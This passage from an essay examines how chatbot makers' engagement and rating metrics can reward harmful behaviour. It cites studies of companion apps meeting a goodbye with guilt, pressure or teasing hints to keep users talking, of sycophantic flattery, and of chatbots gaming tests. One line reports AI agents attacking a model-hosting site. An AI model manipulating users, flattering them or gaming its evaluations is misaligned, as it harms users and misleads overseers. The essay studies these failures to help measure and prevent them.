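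The ranking made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and contented people should be more likely to return. The result counts against the assumption that a product tuned to bring people back will leave them feeling better.

The study was an audit at one point in time, and rating tweets in a survey isn't the same as scrolling past them. Asking people what they want also introduces bias. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from users' political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A chatbot company that replaced engagement metrics with surveys might likewise find that users ask for answers that agree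 with them.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test of engagement metrics because the user has just announced a considered decision to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond to one. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two coders then checked the apps' replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer, or a hint that the user would miss something.

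They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation, so a companion app can evidently let people leave without it.

The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed these replies. A model could learn to write them from fiction, or from training that rewards longer conversations. Chai had published a method that rewards longer conversations, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five, so such training doesn't make these replies inevitable.

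De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or carry on. In another, a separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100:

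| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

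Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but by its averages, people who got the hint sent nearly 16 times as many messages and stayed about six times as long as those who got the neutral reply. These multiples are large partly because almost nobody stayed after the neutral reply, and the hint added less than a minute and a half.

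A company counting messages would have recorded the increase as engagement, but enjoyment didn't explain it. The hint made people curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening after the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

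Retention might have exposed the problem with the needy and forceful replies, which made people much more inclined to quit. But the hint, which kept people longest, didn't increase their intent to quit. A company that used return rates as a check on session length would probably remove the needy and forceful replies and keep the hint. The evidence on quitting is thin, though, because people were imagining an app after reading one exchange. Someone who saw the same trick every evening might tire of it, particularly if what it hinted at was never worth hearing.

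### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven to keep playing a game that no longer gives much pleasure. Ratings come closer to measuring liking, and retention to measuring wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every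 weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. A company that compared the chatbots after one conversation would have greatly overestimated the warm versions' lead in engagement a month later.

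By contrast, signs of wanting increased. Each week, people reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew in every group, and faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. Those who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of a daily routine.

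The researchers sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell or didn't develop |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For nearly two thirds of people, wanting the chatbot and liking it moved together, which makes retention better evidence of quality than the study's main conclusion suggests. But 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and their return visits would mislead a company. Some of them were probably in that group by chance, since weekly answers fluctuate, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person joined that group. When the warm version also discussed emotional subjects and the cold one discussed politics, there was one more for every 11 people.

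Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, although they had found the conversations more engaging at first.

Kirk and colleagues told participants when to talk to the chatbots, so they measured whether people wanted to return rather than whether they did. Still, the study suggests that a longer test doesn't improve every signal. Over time, ratings of engagingness moved closer to people's steady view of how helpful the chatbots were, while attachment moved further from it. Engagingness and attachment both peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and dropped with the warmest, so a company that optimised for either would end up with a similar product. The researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025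 were already close to the moderate level.

### The OpenAI and MIT study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but people could choose to use it for longer. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

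They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They didn't assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum:

| Comparison | How people came to differ | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice with text | Random assignment | Voice users were less lonely and less dependent, after adjusting for time spent |
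| Personal with open-ended conversations | Random assignment | Personal conversations went with more loneliness but less dependence, after adjusting for time spent |
| More with less daily use | Their own choice | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent, had more problematic use and socialised less |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that voice mode made no difference and that the heaviest users did worst. The link with heavy use is the study's clearest pattern, but it is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so the link isn't simply that people who were already lonely talked more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more often. To find out whether longer use causes harm, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use.

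Even the comparison between voice and text is hard to interpret after adjusting for time spent. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. Because voice itself lengthened use, the adjustment compares voice users with text users who chose to chat for unusually long, and the two may be different kinds of people. The increase in daily use, about 42%, can be attributed to the engaging voice because participants were randomly assigned. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that this voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the alternatives. A design change can evidently raise use substantially without clear harm, at least within a month.

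On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the time of year.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that socialising fell and emotional dependence rose among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, about 98 people. They also received 4,076 responses to a survey of ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode and "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups didn't see it as a friend. Users chose whether to answer, and the survey didn't measure their wellbeing, so it adds little to the evidence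 that heavy use is harmful.

An automated analysis of conversations from roughly 6,000 power users found that most rarely or never showed signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or seeking support. For a small group, those signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. A company would learn almost nothing about this group from its average session length or return rate.

The link with heavy use is only a correlation, so it can't show by itself that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People who take the most painkillers are often in the most pain, which doesn't mean that the pills are useless or caused the pain. But retention can still mislead, whichever way the causation runs, because a company that assumed its heaviest users were its most satisfied would be wrong about some of them.

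### OpenAI's usage targets

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". It argues that return visits are a sign of usefulness. That is a reasonable defence of measuring retention, but a weaker one of using retention to choose between models, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when a higher return rate counted in favour of the model HH.

A company can't know whether engagement is healthy unless it also measures users' wellbeing. OpenAI could see how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. But in the spring of 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher who had worried about Replika's users, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried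 risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI has since made changes that probably reduced use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and the company looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The MIT lab found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises, but GPT-5 still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

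In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI, writing that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5%.

The number of daily active users can rise for different reasons. Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on 3.5 days each, or an average of 400 million users a day. OpenAI could gain 5% by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to open the app about 3.7 days a week. Either gain would count equally toward the target for daily active users, whatever its cause. New users might come because friends recommended a useful product. More frequent visits might mean that ChatGPT had become useful for more tasks, or only that its notifications had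 become harder to ignore.

Strong attachment is too rare to produce a 5% rise on its own. Even if all 1.2 million attached users went from never opening ChatGPT on a given day to always opening it, the daily total in this example would rise by only 0.3%, so most of the increase would have to come from ordinary users. That makes the target less sinister than it may sound, but it also means OpenAI could reach it without noticing what had happened to the most attached users.

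On 1 December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 to wide praise, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, but didn't specify which fixes should come first. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that users could expect faster and more reliable answers, a wider range of answers, and more personalisation.

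Users can judge improvements in speed and reliability for themselves, and if they return more often because of them, the return rate reflects quality, as its defenders claim. Personalisation is harder to interpret. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergies gives better recipes, but everything it remembers also makes it harder to switch to a rival. The memo also postponed work on advertising, which usually earns more the longer people stay.

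OpenAI cited a count of daily users to justify retiring GPT-4o in 2026. The people who campaigned to keep the model were strongly attached to it, but such a count gives each of them the same weight as someone who opened it once to convert a recipe.

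## Can ratings be corrected, or must other tests decide?

A company could try to repair its ratings by asking users more precise questions, asking them again later, choosing at random whom to ask, or looking at vulnerable users separately. Each remedy corrects a real fault, but users still can't report errors they never discover. To find those errors, a company needs tests that don't depend on users' opinions, and it has to decide what to do when the tests and the users disagree.

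### Asking separate questions

A thumbs-down can mean that an answer was wrong, unwelcome or too slow. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer*, a tianpan.co blog post for developers, proposes asking three questions instead: was the answer correct, was the experience good, and did you disagree? Developers would ask about correctness only when the user can judge it. A programmer can report whether they accepted a suggested change, but a tax assistant shouldn't ask its user to check the calculation.

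With separate questions, someone who learns that it is too late to appeal a parking fine could express disappointment without marking the answer wrong. But separate questions don't remove the effect of flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the reply, the chatbot's competence and its morals separately, and sycophancy raised all three scores.

The blog post also recommends having a stronger model or a human grader check a sample of rated answers. Suppose a company changes its chatbot's instructions and checks 1,000 rated answers before and after:

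| Rating and grader's verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, correct | 620 | 640 |
| Thumbs-up, wrong | 80 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down, correct | 180 | 140 |
| Thumbs-down, wrong | 120 | 120 |

The positivity rate rises from 70% to 74%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Complaints about wrong answers haven't fallen. The ratings improved because users complained less about correct answers, and the chatbot now gives more wrong answers that people like. The company can see this only because someone other than the user decided which answers were correct.

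### Asking again later

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. One way to measure it is to ask people again after they have acted on an answer.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation and then rate it again later. After a conversation about a trip, for example, a pop-up asks for the first rating. The extension then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrives, the extension shows the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

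Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the ratings that changed went down:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |

One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another checked an answer about a school project against research papers and raised the answer's accuracy rating.

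The evidence is thin. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the tests were independent, there was about a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Being asked repeatedly may also change people's minds, since one participant became more aware of the chatbot's tendency to affirm them.

Delayed ratings also reduce users' privacy somewhat, because the extension has to read their email. It keeps their browsing history on their own computer and shares it only with their permission. A delay helps only people who find out what went wrong, and most of the Claude users who had come to believe conspiracy theories did not.

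### Training with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned delayed ratings into a training method. People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making them too hopeful. This no longer helps if they give the rating after they know the outcome.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulated them. A chatbot advised a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, learned whether the product met the customer's requirement and then judged the advice. The researchers trained one chatbot on these later judgments and another on judgments made before the customer knew the outcome.

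They also measured how much the customer really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest television with the required screen cost $800 and the customer paid $1,000 for another suitable one, the score was 0.8.

Two hundred people then tried one of the two chatbots in a similar shopping task:

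| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that collected ratings at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them. Immediate ratings were correlated with true benefit only for the hindsight-trained chatbot. Training a chatbot on a rating can therefore eliminate that rating's correlation with benefit.

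The task suits the method well because a television either has the required screen or doesn't, whereas it is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone leaves their partner. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they couldn't penalise a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, hindsight training improved the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate judgments worsened it to 0.700.

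### Choosing people or answers at random

A random survey reduces the distortion caused by who chooses to click. Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether they liked an answer, 600 reply, and 75% of those say yes. Whatever the other 400 think, between 45% and 85% of the whole group liked it. That range is wide, but far narrower than it would be if only 0.6% of answers were rated. Random selection doesn't correct for flattery, though, because randomly chosen people may enjoy praise as much as volunteers do.

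Companies can also sample conversations without asking anyone's opinion. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then used automatic labels to count violations of its rules. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy.

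This method covers conversations that nobody rated, and OpenAI can use it before launch. The company calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The method also tests only one new reply, so it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

### Examining vulnerable users separately

An average can hide harm to a small group, so a company might report that group's results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

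Those scores come from difficult test conversations, not from teenagers' ratings. That is sensible, because people may well rate a chatbot highly if it has confirmed their delusions.

Small groups are also hard to study in a live trial. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a trial would need about 1.4 million users to include 1,000 of them. The company would have to infer users' mental health from private conversations.

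Simulated users avoid both problems. For GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI had simulated users draw the chatbot into long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance that changed in response to its replies. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that follow OpenAI's policies. A conversation with 49 good messages and one disastrous message would score 98%, so the worst messages need separate attention.

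### Averages and vetoes

Once a company has a separate test, it must decide how much the result counts. Suppose an A/B test and a fixed sycophancy test give these results for a new version:

| Measure | Old version | New version | Usual difference between versions | Change in usual differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 80% | 82% | 1 point | +2 |
| Users returning daily | 40% | 41% | 0.25 points | +4 |
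| Sycophantic answers | 5% | 15% | 5 points | −2 |

A simple average of the changes in percentage points is −2.3, which would stop the launch. But a company might reasonably object that a one-point rise in daily return is much rarer than a one-point change on the sycophancy test. If it divides each change by the usual difference between versions, the average becomes +1.3 and the new version launches. On that scale, sycophantic answers would have to rise from 5% to 35% to cancel out the gains.

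A guardrail metric can block a launch even when the main measure improves. If the company allows sycophantic answers to rise by at most two points, a new version that exceeds that limit fails, however much people like it.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such a rule. A change must improve at least one success metric and pass every guardrail. Passing a guardrail requires evidence that the change isn't worse than the old version by more than a set margin, so a test too small to provide that evidence counts against the launch.

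For example, if the company ran 200 separate prompts on each chatbot version and both gave sycophantic answers 5% of the time, the new version would still fail because the true rise could plausibly be as high as 3.6 percentage points, above the two-point limit. The company would need to run more prompts to show that the new version was safe enough.

Adding guardrails also raises the chance of blocking a good version by mistake. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Spotify addresses this by designing its tests with enough statistical power for the whole decision.

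The choice of guardrail matters too. In one of Spotify's examples, the team wants people to play more music and uses podcast listening as the guardrail. Both are measures of engagement, so a flattering chatbot could pass any number of guardrails of this kind.

Statistics can't determine how much extra flattery is acceptable. Someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the results and without being rewarded for growth. They need to limit the total amount of flattery as well as the increase from each update. If a company allowed a two-point rise with every update, the flattery rate could go from 5% to 15% in five updates, about a year's worth for GPT-4o.

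### What OpenAI promised and later reported

Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. In May 2025, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", although it didn't announce a threshold for doing so. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.

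Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI sampled replies at random and found sycophancy 69% less common in those to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users.

These results are encouraging, especially those from real use. But OpenAI reported only the relative fall, so we can't tell whether sycophancy had been common or rare. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the training score and the test overlooked the same kinds of flattery, the model could do well on the test and still flatter users in those ways.

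OpenAI has also kept learning from users' preferences. GPT-5 has a router that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on how often users prefer the responses, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI reported that between the versions of 15 August and 3 October, its default model's score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. Language models graded both tests, which were new and deliberately included difficult cases.

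The low August scores show the danger of relying on a single guardrail. GPT-5 had just done much better than GPT-4o on sycophancy, but still handled most of the difficult mental health cases badly. The reverse is also possible, since a chatbot could encourage a lonely user to see friends and still call their weak business plan brilliant.

OpenAI has also introduced vetoes for other risks. It says Astra models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. It introduced this rule and stricter controls on Astra's hacking abilities after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The rule shows that OpenAI can make a test binding, but it isn't evidence that a bad sycophancy score would stop a launch.

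In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its notes on the sycophantic update didn't contain enough information. It now publishes more about some routine updates. *GPT-5.6* (2026), for example, is a separate system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models.

In one case, OpenAI used safety as the goal and user approval as the guardrail. It gave ChatGPT summaries of warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones, to help it recognise users at risk. In internal testing, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. Used this way, user preference could show whether a safety measure had made ordinary answers worse, but a small gain in popularity couldn't justify a less safe version.

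### Complaints and conversations as starting points

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error, checking whether the model repeats that error or makes others. The users' reports identify possible errors, and a separate check determines whether the new answers are correct.

The size of the improvement depends on whether OpenAI counts claims or replies. OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its replies contained an error only 3% less often. The new model made more claims in each reply, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

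*Who's in Charge?* reversed OpenAI's method, starting with risky Claude conversations and then looking at their ratings. This approach can find faults that users like, whereas OpenAI's can find only errors that a user noticed. A company could use both, checking complaints for errors that users notice and a random sample of conversations for the rest.

The Claude analysis also found that high-risk subjects tended to have higher rates of risky conversations in months when they were more popular. The researchers caution that this doesn't show users preferred risky answers. The paper doesn't describe how Anthropic approves models, so it doesn't establish that such a finding would block a launch.

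### What regulators could ask companies to disclose

Rules against fake reviews can help ensure that ratings come from real customers, but they don't reveal whether a company has made its chatbot more flattering to improve those ratings. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists questions whose answers would reveal this. The list has no legal force, but policymakers could use it to decide what to ask.

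The officials ask how companies separate accuracy from user satisfaction in training, and whether they will publish sycophancy results before new releases. They also ask which executives are responsible for the problem, and whether their pay depends on user growth or daily messages. Pay matters for guardrails because an executive with a growth bonus has a reason to choose a generous margin.

The most revealing question is whether a company has run A/B tests of more and less sycophantic chatbots and measured the effect on growth, retention or paid subscriptions. The results would show how much money the company stood to lose by reducing flattery. OpenAI's early tests of GPT-5 against the more sycophantic GPT-4o could provide a rough estimate, but the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would change only the amount of flattery.

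### Are experts' tests any better?

The main objection to letting other tests overrule users is that experts have biases too. The Star (2025) reported that clinicians sometimes disagreed when OpenAI had them judge its models' replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's own testers also judge models partly by taste, and by principles the company wrote.

Fixed tests can also be fragile. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one of them, SycEval. The tester asks a question and then disputes the answer in four increasingly elaborate ways, from simple disagreement to a rebuttal with a citation. A language model counts how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.

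*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined this test and found that the placement of the instruction on answer format changed how often models gave in. Such a detail could determine which of two models looked more sycophantic. But the models gave in to rebuttals of every strength, so the test detected a real weakness but measured it imprecisely.

Developers can also game a test. If a test counts only how often a chatbot abandons correct answers, one that never changes its answers will do well, but it will also reject valid corrections. SycEval therefore records changes from wrong answers to right ones too. Even a test of health advice can reward style. On HealthBench Professional, longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. The deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

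These examples also suggest a reply to the objection. The researchers could discover SycEval's fault by moving an instruction and rerunning the test, and OpenAI could estimate the effect of length and correct for it. Finding out why millions of people clicked thumbs-up is much harder. Developers can also write new tests after training, as OpenAI did for some of Astra's alignment tests, so the model can't have trained on them.

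Separate tests help most when their errors differ from users' errors. If a bad version has a 50% chance of pleasing users and a 20% chance of passing a test, and the two are independent, it has only a 10% chance of doing both. But the errors may overlap, because developers often use language models as judges, and those models may have learned from human feedback to favor agreeable answers, as users do. Human experts should therefore check a sample of the models' judgments.

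The objection is strongest on matters of taste, such as a chatbot's jokes, which users can judge for themselves. A veto is much easier to justify for false claims, hidden failures and harm to a small group, which most users can't detect from their own conversations.
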